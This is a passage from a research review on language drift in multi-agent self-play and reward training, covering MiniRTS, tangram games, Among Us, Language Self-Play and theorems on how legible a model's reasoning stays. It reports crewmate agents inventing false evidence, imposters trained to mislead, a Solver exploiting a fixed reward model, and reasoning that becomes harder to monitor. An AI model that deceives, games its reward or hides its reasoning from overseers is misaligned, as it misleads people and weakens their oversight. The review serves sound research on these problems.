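The larger experiment uses MiniRTS, a strategy game in which a player gathers resources, builds an army and tries to destroy the opponent's town centre. Both agents observe the battle. The speaker chooses from its 500 human instructions, such as "attack with dragon", and the listener reads the instruction and controls every unit, with up to 10²⁴ possible combinations of actions in a turn. Both agents first imitated pairs of people who had divided the work in the same way, in 5,392 games with 76,045 instructions. In self-play, they then faced simple programmed opponents and received a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss or a draw.

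The team created each task variant by reassigning the original attack strengths to different units, which changed how effective each kind of unit is against the others. For example, only archers and dragons can hurt a dragon under the original rules, while only archers and swordmen can in variant B. The variants are therefore a partial version of the mirrored task, because an instruction that leads to a win under one set of rules may lead to a loss under another.

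The multitask listener worked with three speakers, one each for the original rules and variants B and C. All three began as copies of the speaker trained by imitation. A single-task listener trained with one speaker under the original rules.

#### Swapping partners

Jacob and colleagues tested for private conventions by pairing each listener with speakers it had never trained with. One speaker had learned only by imitation, so no reward had changed its use of words. The others had learned by imitation and then from reward under variants D, E and F, which neither listener had played.

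The table shows the percentage of games won. "Longer" means three times as many games in each version of the rules.

| Speaker | Rules | Single-task listener | Single-task, longer | Multitask listener | Multitask, longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training partner | Original | 65.7 | 86.9 | 76.5 | 90.6 |
| Imitation only | Original | 48.4 | 59.2 | 60.7 | 67.2 |
| Trained for variant D | D | 74.8 | 85.9 | 88.3 | 89.1 |
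| Trained for variant E | E | 57.5 | 68.7 | 72.9 | 76.6 |
| Trained for variant F | F | 73.2 | 83.8 | 87.3 | 92.3 |

Paired with the imitation-trained speaker, the multitask listener won 60.7% of games and the single-task listener won 48.4%. The imitation-trained pair had won 30.3% before self-play. The multitask listener did better in every comparison at equal training per version, which Jacob and colleagues take as evidence of less semantic drift.

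Their interpretation is plausible, but the 12-point gap overstates the evidence for it. The multitask listener trained on 45,000 games, 15,000 in each of three versions of the rules, while the single-task listener trained on only 15,000. A fairer comparison is with the single-task listener that also trained on 45,000 games. Against that listener, the multitask listener's advantage with the imitation-trained speaker shrinks to 1.5 points, about one standard error for tests of 2,000 games. With the other speakers, the advantage is between 2.4 and 4.2 points, which is too large to be due to chance in the test games.

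The win rate also depends on how well a listener fights. The multitask listener already led by 10.8 points when each listener played with its training partner, so its 12.3-point lead with the imitation-trained speaker adds little evidence about understanding. Fighting skill may also explain some of its advantage on variants D, E and F, because it had practised under three sets of rules and may have coped better with new ones.

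Two checks confirm that the multitask listener was at least following instructions. On variant D, its win rate was 88.3% with the speaker trained for that variant, 41% with a speaker trained for another variant, and 33.2% with a speaker that chose instructions at random. There are no matching figures for the single-task listener, so it is unclear whether that listener relied less on the meaning of the instructions.

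The significance tests, like those in the translation game, compare particular models rather than training methods. The team trained several agents in each setting and used their results in 100 games to choose which ones to test.

Training on several tasks did not always produce better players. In a separate experiment with three other variants, the multitask agents beat the single-task ones by 2.7 points on variant G and 4.0 on variant J, but trailed by 2.8 on variant H, and by 7.9 there after longer training.

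#### Which words changed

As a more direct test, Jacob and colleagues gave the listeners instructions to build a particular unit, such as a spearman, and recorded which unit they built whenever they built one. The resulting table shows, for each unit named in an instruction, the probability that the listener builds each type of unit. If a listener always obeys, all the probability is on the diagonal, where the built unit matches the named one.

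The off-diagonal entries added up to 2.98 for the single-task listener and 1.98 for the multitask one. If the table covers peasants and the five kinds of fighter, the maximum is 6, so the single-task listener built the wrong unit about half the time and the multitask listener still did so about a third of the time. These error rates are better evidence of reduced drift than the win rates, because building the wrong unit does not depend only on fighting skill.

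The comparison does not include the listener from before self-play, so it is unclear how much of that misreading is drift. People do not always follow instructions exactly, and an agent trained to imitate them may build the wrong unit even before self-play begins. If that earlier listener already had an off-diagonal total of, for example, 1.5, self-play added 1.48 with one task and 0.48 with three, so the extra tasks prevented about two thirds of the drift. If its total was zero, they prevented only about a third.

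The meaning of "swordman" changed more than those of the other unit names, and the listener often built a spearman instead. Jacob and colleagues suggest this is because spearmen are slightly stronger overall under the original rules. A listener that misreads "swordman" as "spearman" then wins a little more often, and the reward reinforces the mistake.

Unlike in the relabelling argument, the reward here favours a particular change of meaning, because the speaker sometimes asks for a unit that is not the best choice. The listener can correct these poor requests by disobeying them, and if it does so repeatedly, the word's meaning changes. The same mechanism exists in the single-parameter game, where the listener earns more reward by doing the opposite of bad advice.

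The spearman's advantage must come from something other than the attack strengths, since swordmen, spearmen and cavalry form a balanced cycle, each strong against one of the others and weak against the other. Varying the attack strengths can still make the misreading hurt the listener's performance. Under variant B, a listener that builds spearmen instead of swordmen gives up a unit that can fight dragons. The multitask listener therefore has an incentive to keep the two words apart that the single-task listener lacks.

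This suggests that developers should choose extra tasks based on which words' meanings they need to protect. A variant that left spearmen slightly better than swordmen would not protect the meaning of "swordman", however much it changed the rest of the game.

### One model that both understands and describes

*CoGen* (Gul and Artzi, 2024) trains a single model both to describe pictures and to understand other people's descriptions. Because its partners are people, the model has no second network to form a private code with. Its language can still drift if it learns only from whether its own descriptions succeed, because it then gets no examples of how a person would have described the same thing.

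The pictures are tangrams, abstract figures made of seven simple shapes. Both players see the same ten, and the speaker writes one description so that the listener can pick the target. The team first fine-tuned a vision-language model with eight billion parameters on only 104 successful games between people. The model then played four rounds of games with crowd workers, with 2,000 games in each role in the first round and 3,500 in the last. After each round, the team retrained the model on all the results so far, with a reward of 1 for success and −1 for failure.

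They linked the two roles in two ways. In data sharing, a success in one role becomes a training example for the other. If a person writes "swan facing right" and the model picks the correct tangram, the model also learns to produce that description for that tangram. With a reward of 1, this is the same as a supervised update on a human sentence. In joint inference, the model uses each role to check the other's output. As a speaker, it samples ten descriptions and sends the one that would make it most confident in picking the target as a listener, much as the rerankers do.

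The table compares the full system with a baseline that uses neither link. Understanding is how well the model guesses from human descriptions, and describing is how well people guess from the model's descriptions.

| System | Understanding, first round | Understanding, last round | Describing, first round | Describing, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 42.6% | 58.0% | 48.5% | 61.0% |
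| Both links | 53.3% | 72.8% | 52.0% | 78.1% |

The gains came from training the model, since people hardly adapted to it. When the team tested the first-round version of the full system again in the last round, its success was only 0.4 points higher in understanding and 2.6 points higher in describing.

To measure drift, Gul and Artzi had every system describe the same pictures and compared the results with human descriptions using MAUVE, which scores how closely the distribution of a model's texts matches that of human texts. The baseline moved away from human language over the four rounds, although people understood it better each round. The full system moved closer to human language, mostly because of data sharing, with some further help from joint inference.

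The baseline also used one set of parameters for the listener and the speaker. As a listener it processed thousands of human descriptions, yet the descriptions it produced still became less like them, so sharing a network between understanding and describing did not prevent drift. The descriptions stayed humanlike when successful human descriptions also became examples for the speaker. The anchor therefore resembles S2P's supervised updates, with new human data in every round.

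Data sharing uses only descriptions that led the model to a correct guess. Gul and Artzi left out failures because a wrong guess might reflect an unclear description or a listener's mistake, and converting them did not help in early trials. This is sensible, but it biases the examples towards language the model can already interpret. In the first round, the full system guessed correctly in 53% of its 2,000 games as a listener, so it could learn to speak from only about 1,070 human descriptions.

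Perhaps partly for this reason, every system's vocabulary shrank. It shrank least in the full system, which also introduced the most new words in later rounds. People still used a much wider range of words than any of the models. The full system's descriptions of a given tangram also varied most with the other pictures on display. This suggests that it adapted them to what the listener had to rule out, though the measure counts any variation in wording.

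MAUVE pools all the descriptions, so it would not detect a consistent swap of two words. Such a swap would lower the success of human listeners, though, because they would choose the wrong tangram if "left" had come to mean "right". Together, the two measures are good evidence that the full system stayed close to human language in both wording and meaning. However, the players were a fixed group of 41 experienced workers, so the study does not show how well newcomers would have done.

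### Later tests with unfamiliar partners

Later researchers have tested whether varied tasks prevent private conventions, but mostly with agents that coordinate through actions. These agents start without any human conventions, so the experiments can show whether variety makes agents easier for unfamiliar partners to work with, but not whether it preserves a human meaning.

Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, found that agents coordinated better with new partners when they had trained on varied layouts. In a simple game, two agents on a grid have to reach different green squares. Agents that trained on one layout settled on a convention about who goes where and did badly with partners from other training runs. Agents that trained with changing positions scored 0.931 with new partners on a layout they had never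 seen, where a perfect partner would score 0.955.

The team then studied Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. Agents that trained with one partner across a vast range of kitchens worked better with unfamiliar agents than those that trained with many partners in one kitchen. Eighty people who played with the agents scored more with the one trained in many kitchens than with one trained on a population of partners, and they found it the least frustrating. A specialised method trained in the test kitchens still scored higher.

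Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, found a limit to this approach. In their foraging game, there are two goals, and both agents must go to the same one. Agents that trained with one partner and many goal positions coped well with new positions but not with new partners. When the positions and the partner were both new, these agents scored about half as much as agents that had also trained with a population of partners.

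The relabelling argument offers an explanation. "Meet at the left goal" and "meet at the right goal" both work in every layout, so changing the layout does not favour either rule. A partner that follows the other rule exposes the problem, as additional answerers did in visual dialogue. The combined method also did best in Overcooked with 73 human players, but the agents had also learned to predict the next state of the game, so this result does not isolate the effect of varied partners.

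The card game Hanabi is closer to language. Players see everyone's cards but their own and can give each other a limited number of hints about a card's colour or rank. Hints must be true, so private conventions can only affect what a true hint implies, such as "play this card now". In *A Generalist Hanabi Agent*, Sudhakar, Nekoei and colleagues (2025) trained one agent on games with two, three, four and five players. It seemed to play better with agents trained by other methods than versions trained on only one game size did. The team did only three training runs per method, and its agents also read the game as text, which by itself made them much better with unfamiliar partners.

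Freezing the listener is still simpler when it already understands the language well. Stöpler, Asadli and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards*, cite the work on multitask training but keep their listener fixed. Their speaker summarises a passage, and the listener answers a question about the passage using only the summary. The questions cover many subjects, so the speaker has to convey varied information even though the listener does not learn.

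The fixed listener did not keep the sentences grammatical. When the team penalized the speaker for each word, the speaker began to drop words like "the" and "of" because the listener did not need them. When the team penalized text to which the listener assigned low probability, the grammar stayed close to that of the original model. Neither penalty improved the speaker's grammar, which had been the aim of the study.

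## Self-play with large language models

Large language models start self-play with far better English than the translation and captioning models in the earlier experiments, so developers rely less on human dialogues from the task. Instead, they use a KL penalty against the starting model, predictions that the game can check, or scores from another model. These anchors usually keep messages readable. It is harder to tell whether the words keep their meanings, because most teams report only task scores.

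### Finding the imposter

Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters to play a version of the video game *Among Us*. Five players move between rooms on a small grid. Four are crewmates, who win by finishing their tasks or by voting out the fifth player, the imposter. The imposter kills crewmates and wins when only one crewmate is left. When someone reports a body, each survivor speaks twice, in messages of up to 20 tokens, and then everyone votes. The players receive all observations as text, such as "You see Player Green leaving to room 2."

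The team used no human games. An agent learns little about any single message from winning or losing, so they added two training signals based on the imposter's identity, which is available from the game software. Before the discussion and between messages, the software queries every living crewmate about whom it would vote for and records the probabilities.

The listening objective trains each crewmate to name the right player. Its loss is

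−log p(true imposter | everything the crewmate has seen and heard).

A crewmate that assigns the imposter a probability of 0.25 has a loss of 1.39, and one that assigns 0.8 has a loss of 0.22. This is supervised learning in which the correct answer comes from the game rather than a person.

The speaking reward is the change that a message causes in the crewmates' beliefs:

r = B_after − B_before,

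where B is the sum of the probabilities that living crewmates give to the true imposter. If a message moves three crewmates from 0.25, 0.25 and 0.4 to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6, the speaker earns 0.6. The imposter trains on the opposite reward, so it learns to mislead.

The relabelling argument still applies even though the crewmates have a true answer to learn from, because they could all swap "Green" and "Red" without changing their rewards. The training guards against this and other kinds of drift with a KL penalty against the original language model, an extra prediction task, and one crewmate that never learns from the game's reward.

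The frozen crewmate was trained beforehand on the listening objective alone, in games where the original model wrote the discussions, so it is a fixed listener on a team whose other members learn together. Suppose the speaker has two living teammates, one frozen and one still learning, and an ordinary accusation raises each one's belief by 0.2. Leaving aside the speaker's own belief, the reward for the message is 0.4. A private code that only the learning teammate understands would have to raise that teammate's belief by 0.4 to match that. The frozen crewmate therefore makes a private code less rewarding, though it does not rule one out.

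### Win rates and the effect of each term

The original model won less than 20% of games, as did a version with 7 billion parameters. Training with a reward for winning and completing tasks raised the win rate considerably, and the full method doubled the win rate of reward alone. Most of that further gain came from the listening objective rather than the speaking reward. When Sarkar and colleagues then trained crewmates and imposters against each other over several rounds, the crewmates' win rate settled between 51% and 56%, depending on the run.

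The team had to keep the listening objective throughout training. A model that had already learned to identify imposters quickly lost that ability when trained on reward alone, and voted for every player with equal probability. Lowe and colleagues similarly found that agents need to keep returning to human examples during self-play.

The safeguards for language have no comparable win rates. The team describes what went wrong during development, without giving numbers:

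| Safeguard | What happened when it was weak or missing |
|---|---|
| KL penalty | Within a few iterations, the agents wrote random tokens and stopped improving |
| One frozen crewmate | Crewmates sometimes learned to stay silent and vote out whoever spoke |
| Predicting the next observation | Tokens meant for game actions appeared in the discussion |

The silent crewmates are an especially clear case of co-adaptation. They sent blank messages on their turns, so only the imposter said anything. Silence had come to mean "I am a crewmate", and crewmates using this convention won nearly every game in the first round of self-play. An imposter that knew the convention could have defeated it by staying silent too, and a crewmate from outside the team would have been voted out for talking. A KL penalty protects only partly against this, because a short blank message can incur a small penalty even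 if the reference model would seldom send one.

The third safeguard makes the objective multitask: besides choosing actions and messages, the agent learns to predict the next observation the game will show it. Without this task, rewarding action tokens during play also made those tokens more likely in conversation. The game's software generates the observations, so they are not human data, but they are accurate and in plain English. According to the team, predicting them also made the agents' own messages resemble them, which should help an unfamiliar partner.

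This multitask idea has also been used outside self-play. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues mixed updates on pretraining text into reward training to preserve abilities that training on the reward alone would have weakened.

### Whether the crewmates' words kept their meaning

Trained crewmates usually named a suspect, and naming a player generally made the others more likely to vote against that player. The crewmates also gave evidence, for example that Player Green was leaving the room where the body lay, but they often made it up.

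This is because the speaking reward depends on whether listeners end up suspecting the right player, so a false report about the imposter earns as much as a true one if it is equally convincing. Like the false concessions in the negotiation game, such a lie need not involve semantic drift. But if crewmates write "Player Green is leaving" whenever they suspect Green, their teammates may learn to read it as just an accusation, while a person would still read it as a report of something seen.

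Some sentences in the published dialogues are hard to interpret. In one dialogue, Player Red accuses Player Orange, who is the imposter, and then writes "I am Player Orange". Another crewmate says that Orange killed Red, who is alive and taking part in the discussion. The group votes Orange out anyway. The players seem to respond mainly to the name, whatever the rest of the sentence says. These are a few selected samples from a small model, though, so they could reflect poor English from the start rather than drift.

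Sarkar and colleagues could have tested this directly by comparing the messages with the game's record of where every player went. This would have shown how often "leaving" described an actual departure before and after training, but they report no such count. No person played with the agents or tried to identify the imposter from the agents' discussions. The researchers also trained three separate teams but did not report a test that mixed them, which could have revealed conventions private to each team.

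Before the reward stage, training on the listening objective raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's perplexity on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, from 6.2 to 7.3. Its accuracy at identifying imposters rose from 20% to 62%. The paper reports no other measure of general language ability, and no perplexity for the agents trained on reward, where drift was more likely.

In *Multi-agent KTO*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had several different models play Werewolf, another hidden-role game, and trained on responses marked as desirable or unacceptable. Different models are less likely than copies of one model to settle on the same private convention. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) rewards agents both for inferring hidden information and for influencing group decisions. Its software records each game's hidden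 state alongside the messages, which researchers would need to check whether the messages are true.

### One model as challenger, solver and judge

The crewmates in *Among Us* benefit from understanding each other, so a private code can help them. Two players who are pure opponents don't have that incentive. In *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2024) used a game in which an attacker tries to make a defender unknowingly say a secret word. The defender wins by guessing the word, so the attacker has no reason to develop a code that would reveal it.

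The model first imitated games played by GPT-4, with a KL penalty for diverging from its initial version, to preserve its general language abilities. In self-play, the penalty was for diverging from the model as it was just before each update. This limits how far the model moves in each round, but the movements can add up because the reference model changes too. The reported results are scores on reasoning benchmarks, which improved over three rounds but do not measure what the model's words meant in the game.

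*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) also removed the fixed game. A single model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, alternates between two roles. As the Challenger, it writes an instruction, and as the Solver, it writes several answers. A separate reward model scores each answer. The Solver learns to raise the score, while the Challenger earns the negative of the average score, so it learns to write instructions that the Solver answers badly.

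The easiest way to defeat the Solver may be to write nonsense. A KL penalty against the starting model discourages this, and the team says it prevents sequences without any semantic meaning. In some experiments, however, play still degenerated into what they call "adversarial nonsense", and with one reward model the Solver answered most requests in Python, even when code was clearly unhelpful.

The reward model stays fixed, so it and the Solver can't develop a new code. But the Solver can find answers that the reward model scores too highly, just as the speakers in Wang, White and colleagues' work found meaningless strings that worked on a fixed listener.

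To prevent this, Kuba and colleagues added a quality reward for both roles. The starting model scores each instruction together with its answer, giving one point for each of seven criteria met. The criteria include whether the task is clear, whether the answer addresses it and whether the user is likely to understand the answer.

A made-up example shows how the quality reward changes the Challenger's incentive. Suppose the reward model scores answers to a nonsensical instruction at −2 on average, and answers to a clear but difficult one at −0.5. Without the quality reward, the Challenger receives 2 for the nonsensical instruction and 0.5 for the clear one. If the quality reward adds 1 point for the nonsensical exchange and 5 for the clear one, the totals become 3 and 5.5, so the Challenger now receives more for the clear instruction.

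The judge here is a frozen copy of the model that the Solver started from, so it shares the Solver's misunderstandings and can't serve as an outside check on meaning. If the starting model treats "inflammable" as meaning "fireproof", the judge may give a dangerously wrong answer full marks for clarity and helpfulness. The KL penalty can't correct the mistake either, because it is measured against the same starting model. Freezing the judge stops it from drifting along with the Solver, but doesn't add any knowledge of human usage that the starting model lacked.

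The results are win rates against the starting model on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions. GPT-4o chooses the better answer. The starting model would score about 33% against itself because the team counts ties separately.

| Training | From the starting model | From a model already trained on existing instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on existing instructions | 40.9% | 40.9% (no further training) |
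| Self-play without the quality reward | 40.1% | 40.0% |
| Self-play with the quality reward | 40.6% | 43.1% |

The quality reward made almost no difference in the first comparison and a difference of about three points in the second. Most of the improvement from 40.9% to 43.1% came from a small part of the benchmark, the 80 open-ended Vicuna questions, where the win rate rose from 28.7% to 46.3%. The team also switched to a more reliable reward model for these experiments, so the table does not show how well the quality reward prevents the Python answers that motivated it.

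The paper gives only task scores and sample exchanges. The sample instructions remain fluent but become less reasonable. The Challenger's example after 500 iterations is a question about how Montessori classrooms differ from traditional ones, and its example after 1,500 is a request for a new programming language in under 1,000 characters. GPT-4o, a separate judge, would probably penalize obvious misuses of words, but its preference for one answer over another does not measure what either would convey to a person.

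### Alternating games with checkable answers

*Vision-Zero* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) alternates self-play with a task that has a correct answer. It uses a picture version of the party game "Who Is the Spy?", in which four civilians see the same image and the spy sees a blank one. Each player gives two clues about the image, and the civilians then vote on who the spy is.

Training alternates between the clues and the votes. When the model trains on clues, players lose reward for attracting votes, and the spy's reward is the negative of the civilians' total. When it trains on votes, a civilian earns 1 for identifying the spy, −0.5 for saying it is unsure and −1 for a wrong vote. Training switches to clues once the civilians find the spy at least 90% of the time and are rarely unsure. It switches back when their error rate reaches 40% or they are unsure half the time.

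This resembles the alternating schedule of supervised self-play, but the second task supplies no human sentences. A correct vote identifies the spy without establishing what the clues mean, so the relabelling argument still applies, as it did in the visual dialogue games. The anchor on wording is a KL penalty on both tasks, which the team says prevents degenerate utterances.

Alternation was meant to keep the model improving, not to counter drift. On LogicVista, a test of visual reasoning, the alternating model scored two points higher than one trained only on clues and one point higher than one trained only on votes. Differences this small could be due to chance.

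The benchmark results are only indirect evidence that the clues kept their usual meanings. After training on computer-generated scenes, the model's average on six reasoning and mathematics benchmarks rose from 41.1 to 44.3. A model that had confused common words in general would probably do worse. But a listener can learn a partner's habits and still understand ordinary English, as Noukhovitch and colleagues found in the translation game.

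The trained model also won 71% of 100 games against its untrained version, up from 50%. Its games as the spy partly check whether it used words in the ordinary way, because its clues had to convince civilians that had never adapted to it. A private code could have helped it when it played the civilians, and the 71% combines both roles. The paper doesn't directly measure word meaning or test whether people understood the clues.

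Konyushkova and colleagues had used a simpler method for their image-guessing game: they fine-tuned only on successful dialogues. To exclude lucky guesses, they put the target in each possible position and kept a dialogue only if the guesser found it every time. With one set of photographs, success in the game rose from 20.3% to 24.4%, and accuracy on separate yes-or-no questions about images rose from 73.0% to 79.8%. The repeated test removes errors caused by an image's position, but it uses the same guesser each time, so it would not catch a misunderstanding that the guesser shares with the describer. The published results are again task scores.

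#### Diplomacy without a KL penalty

Nearly all of these methods use a KL penalty, but in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined text from a run without one, in which the much larger Qwen3-235B learned to play Diplomacy. Over 25 training steps, the model increasingly adopted the manner of Napoleon, including royal titles. They also found degenerate outputs and switches between languages.

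The model began to send duplicate messages, obviously because it earned 0.02 points for each message it sent during movement phases. It also began to write duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing. Yan and colleagues interpret this as a rewarded habit spreading to a similar activity.

These changes are milder than those in the *Among Us* agents, which produced random tokens when their penalty was too weak. A larger model may be more resistant, but the runs also differed in their rewards, length and training method. To trace changes in the text, the team fed it to another language model and recorded which of that model's internal features became active. This method can detect more talk of empires, but the team did not use it to test whether "alliance" still meant an alliance.

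### Tests with people

Vaduguru and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that people can understand a large model trained in simulated games. Their speaker model learned to prefer the shortest description that a simulated listener interpreted correctly, and people did well when given its messages about photographs.

The team used no records of people playing the repeated game, but the listener for photographs was first trained on captions that people wrote and then kept fixed. The anchor is therefore paired human data, which influences the speaker through the listener's guesses.

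The speaker also did well with tangrams, which have no standard names. Over a game, its messages to people became 29% shorter while their success rose by 27%. By the last repetition of a picture, people responded to it faster than to the comparison speakers. In one game with photographs, it stopped mentioning kites because two of the pictures showed them.

Both parts of the training signal mattered. A speaker trained only for success was understood more often, but its messages were much longer and did not get shorter. With a speaker trained only for brevity, a GPT-5-mini listener's accuracy was close to chance. When the main speaker described a picture again, it introduced few new words, and fewer over time, so it was reusing its earlier wording consistently. People's correct choices show that they understood the descriptions.

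A gap between a model's success with people and its success with another model does not by itself prove that training caused drift. Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, found a large gap without any self-play training. Pairs took turns describing ten tangrams to each other, and each tangram came up once in each of five blocks.

| Pair | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy by the end | Words per message at the start | Words per message by the end |
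|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 20 | 6 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% | 58 | 56 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | 70% | – | 30 |

Pairs of GPT-5 copies quickly became almost perfectly accurate, but mixed pairs of a person and GPT-5 did not. People mostly compared the figures to familiar things, such as an ice skater, while the model tended to describe their geometry. In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues instructed GPT-5 to use short, humanlike comparisons. Its messages became as short as people's, and mixed pairs became somewhat more accurate but still did worse than pairs of people.

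A study of drift in large models therefore needs to test the model with people both before and after self-play. With only the later test, a difference in how people and the model interpreted the pictures before self-play could be mistaken for a private language. None of the self-play studies of social deduction, instructions or visual clues described here made this comparison.

Researchers can also test individual words. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) proposes showing agents the same events, checking whether they apply a term the same way, and letting them rely only on terms with little disagreement. Repeating the test later can reveal drift. The procedure reduced disagreement by 72% to 96% in simulations and by 51% with fine-tuned language models. As with cross-play, agents can agree on a meaning that differs from the human one, so at least one participant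 has to apply the words as people do.

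## Limits on drift under supervised and reward training

Sullivan and Koller prove three theorems about how far training can move a model's language from human usage. They study one model's written reasoning rather than dialogue. In their setup, called reinforcement learning with verifiable reward, the model reads a question, writes out its reasoning and gives an answer, which earns a reward of 1 if correct and 0 otherwise.

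The results are relevant to self-play because the reward again does not depend on the wording, so the relabelling argument applies to the reasoning. The same network writes the reasoning and uses it, so writer and reader always change together, like a speaker and listener trained jointly. No partner has to understand the text, but developers still want to follow it because it can reveal what a model is about to do.

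### What the theorems establish

Write x for a question, z for the reasoning and y for the answer. Let P be the distribution of what people write and π the model's. Drift is

LD(π) = E_x [ KL( P(z, y | x) ‖ π(z, y | x) ) ],

the KL(human‖model) direction, averaged over questions. It covers the reasoning and the answer together, which matters a good deal later.

Sullivan and Koller define a reward run as any sequence of models whose expected reward never falls, and a supervised run as any sequence of models whose cross-entropy on the training data never rises. They assume that texts have a maximum length and that people, the supervised data and the models all give every possible text a nonzero probability.

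Theorem 1 concerns reward runs. From any starting model,

sup LD(π_n) = ∞,

so no finite number limits the drift. The proof takes the reasoning that people are least likely to write for each question and follows it with the correct answer. It then mixes this one response into the starting model, whose share shrinks to 1/(n+1). Reward never drops below its starting value, while everything people normally write becomes vanishingly rare.

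The drift in this construction grows slowly, and is close to ln(n+1) if the starting model matches people exactly. When the model writes the same bizarre text 99.9% of the time, the drift is only 6.9 nats, so reasoning can become useless to a reader long before the drift looks large. Whether the drift can grow without bound also depends on the direction of the divergence. KL(model‖human) cannot exceed −ln of the probability of the least likely human text, which is finite under the same assumptions.

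Theorem 2 gives supervised runs a finite limit γ, which depends on the starting model and the data:

sup LD(π_n) ≤ γ < ∞.

For a single question, with D as the distribution of the training data, the proof splits the drift into two parts:

LD(π) = KL(P‖D) + E_P[ ln(D/π) ].

The distance from people to the data, KL(P‖D), is fixed. The other part of the expression is at most r_max · KL(D‖π) + (r_max − r_min), where r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest values of P/D across all texts. Supervised training never raises KL(D‖π), so the starting value of KL(D‖π) limits the whole expression.

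How much this guarantees depends on the data. If people wrote the data for the same questions, both ratios are 1, and the limit is the drift of the starting model. Otherwise the limit can be very large. For example, if people produce some piece of reasoning 1% of the time and the data contain it once in a million, r_max is at least 10,000, and a model that starts 5 nats from the data has a limit of about 60,000 nats or more. With such data, the limit on drift from supervised updates is finite but too large to be useful.

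Theorem 3 says that capping drift caps reward. For every ε ≥ 0 there is a larger δ such that

max { reward : LD(π) ≤ δ } > max { reward : LD(π) ≤ ε }.

A perfect model always gives the most likely correct answer. People sometimes give other answers, to which the perfect model assigns zero probability, so its drift is infinite. Mixing a little of the perfect model into the best model within the drift cap ε raises the reward. No model within the cap can have a higher reward than the best one, so the mixture must exceed the cap.

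### When accuracy counts as drift

Sullivan and Koller conclude that developers of the most capable models cannot make reasoning easier to monitor during reward training without harming performance. Their proof doesn't support a conclusion that strong, because it uses no property of the reasoning's wording and would apply equally to a model whose reasoning was a single meaningless symbol.

Suppose people solve a problem correctly 90% of the time. A model gives the right answer more often, but whatever answer it gives, it writes exactly the reasoning that a person giving that answer would write. Every word then keeps its human meaning. If a is the model's accuracy, its drift is still

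0.9 ln(0.9/a) + 0.1 ln(0.1/(1 − a)).

| Accuracy | Drift in nats |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0 |
| 99% | 0.14 |
| 99.9% | 0.37 |
| 99.9999% | 1.06 |
| 100% | Infinite |

These are also the smallest values that any model with that accuracy could have. With a cap of 1.06 nats, the model would lose one correct answer in a million on this problem. The trade-off in Theorem 3 is negligible here, and all of it comes from the model making fewer mistakes than people do.

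The paper concedes that the drift can come entirely from the answers, but replies that this changes what the reasoning means on problems people usually get wrong. A model that kept the human reasoning and still answered correctly would write mistaken reasoning followed by right answers, so the reasoning would no longer mean what it used to. That is true of such a model, but another model could write correct human solutions more often than people do. Even if people succeed only once in a million attempts, 99% accuracy requires a drift of just 4.6 nats over the whole text.

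The reply is stronger as a prediction about training. When correct human reasoning is that rare, the model seldom samples any for the reward to reinforce, and it may find another route first. Theorem 3 doesn't cover which route training finds, and Sullivan and Koller offer no experiment on it. They acknowledge that they have not established how steeply reward rises with permitted drift, so the size of the trade-off on real tasks is unknown.

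None of the theorems covers a mixed objective such as supervised self-play. Theorem 1 assumes that the reward does not depend on wording, but adding a supervised loss makes the objective depend on it. The 1/λ limit derived earlier applies when the supervised term is weighted.

### Three small models learning arithmetic

The experiment tests whether reward training produces more drift than supervised training in practice. Sullivan and Koller used small versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, that had not been instruction-trained. They trained each model on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems with written solutions, using either the solutions or reward alone. They ran each combination of model and method five times with different random seeds, for 30 runs in all.

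To measure legibility, the team cut off each piece of reasoning at every 10% of its length, from 0% to 90%. Three other small language models then guessed the final answer without seeing the question. A guess counted if it matched the trained model's final answer, whether or not that answer was correct. In a second test, the other four runs of the same model and training method made the guesses.

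The last two columns below show legibility after reward training minus legibility after supervised training, summed over the cut-off points. Negative numbers mean reward training left the reasoning harder to follow than supervised training did. Accuracy before training counts a correct answer anywhere in the output.

| Model | Accuracy before | After reward | After supervision | Gap for outside readers | Gap for other runs |
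|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 | −0.17 |
| Gemma | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 | −0.09 |
| Qwen | 61% | 79% | 63% | +0.02 | +0.56 |

Qwen already had most of the skill, but it often solved the problem and then kept writing new ones, and training counted only the last answer. About two thirds of its gain came from learning to stop. Llama and Gemma had to learn much more of the task, and only they became less legible than their supervised counterparts. The team explains drift as a side effect of discovering new behaviour.

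The pattern fits that explanation, but the evidence is weak because only one model, Qwen, did not drift, and it differs from the others in more than its starting accuracy. Differences in final accuracy are a smaller concern, because the team also compared versions with similar accuracy and found gaps for outside readers of −0.28, −0.18 and +0.01.

The gaps are probably small. The areas probably count each tenth of the text as one step, in which case the Llama gap averages under three percentage points. If they instead counted the whole text as length 1, Qwen's 0.56 would require an average difference of over 60 percentage points, which seems implausible because that average includes points where readers had seen almost nothing.

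It is also unclear which training method changed the models' legibility. The team did not measure legibility before training, so reward may have made Llama harder to follow, or the tidy human solutions may have made it easier. The test also does not isolate language, because reasoning that skips steps would do badly even if every word kept its ordinary meaning. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) developed a similar test, with the same limitation, and applied it to 84,000 pieces of reasoning from 12 models. The best-performing and the most efficient models produced some of the least useful reasoning for weaker models trying to finish a task.

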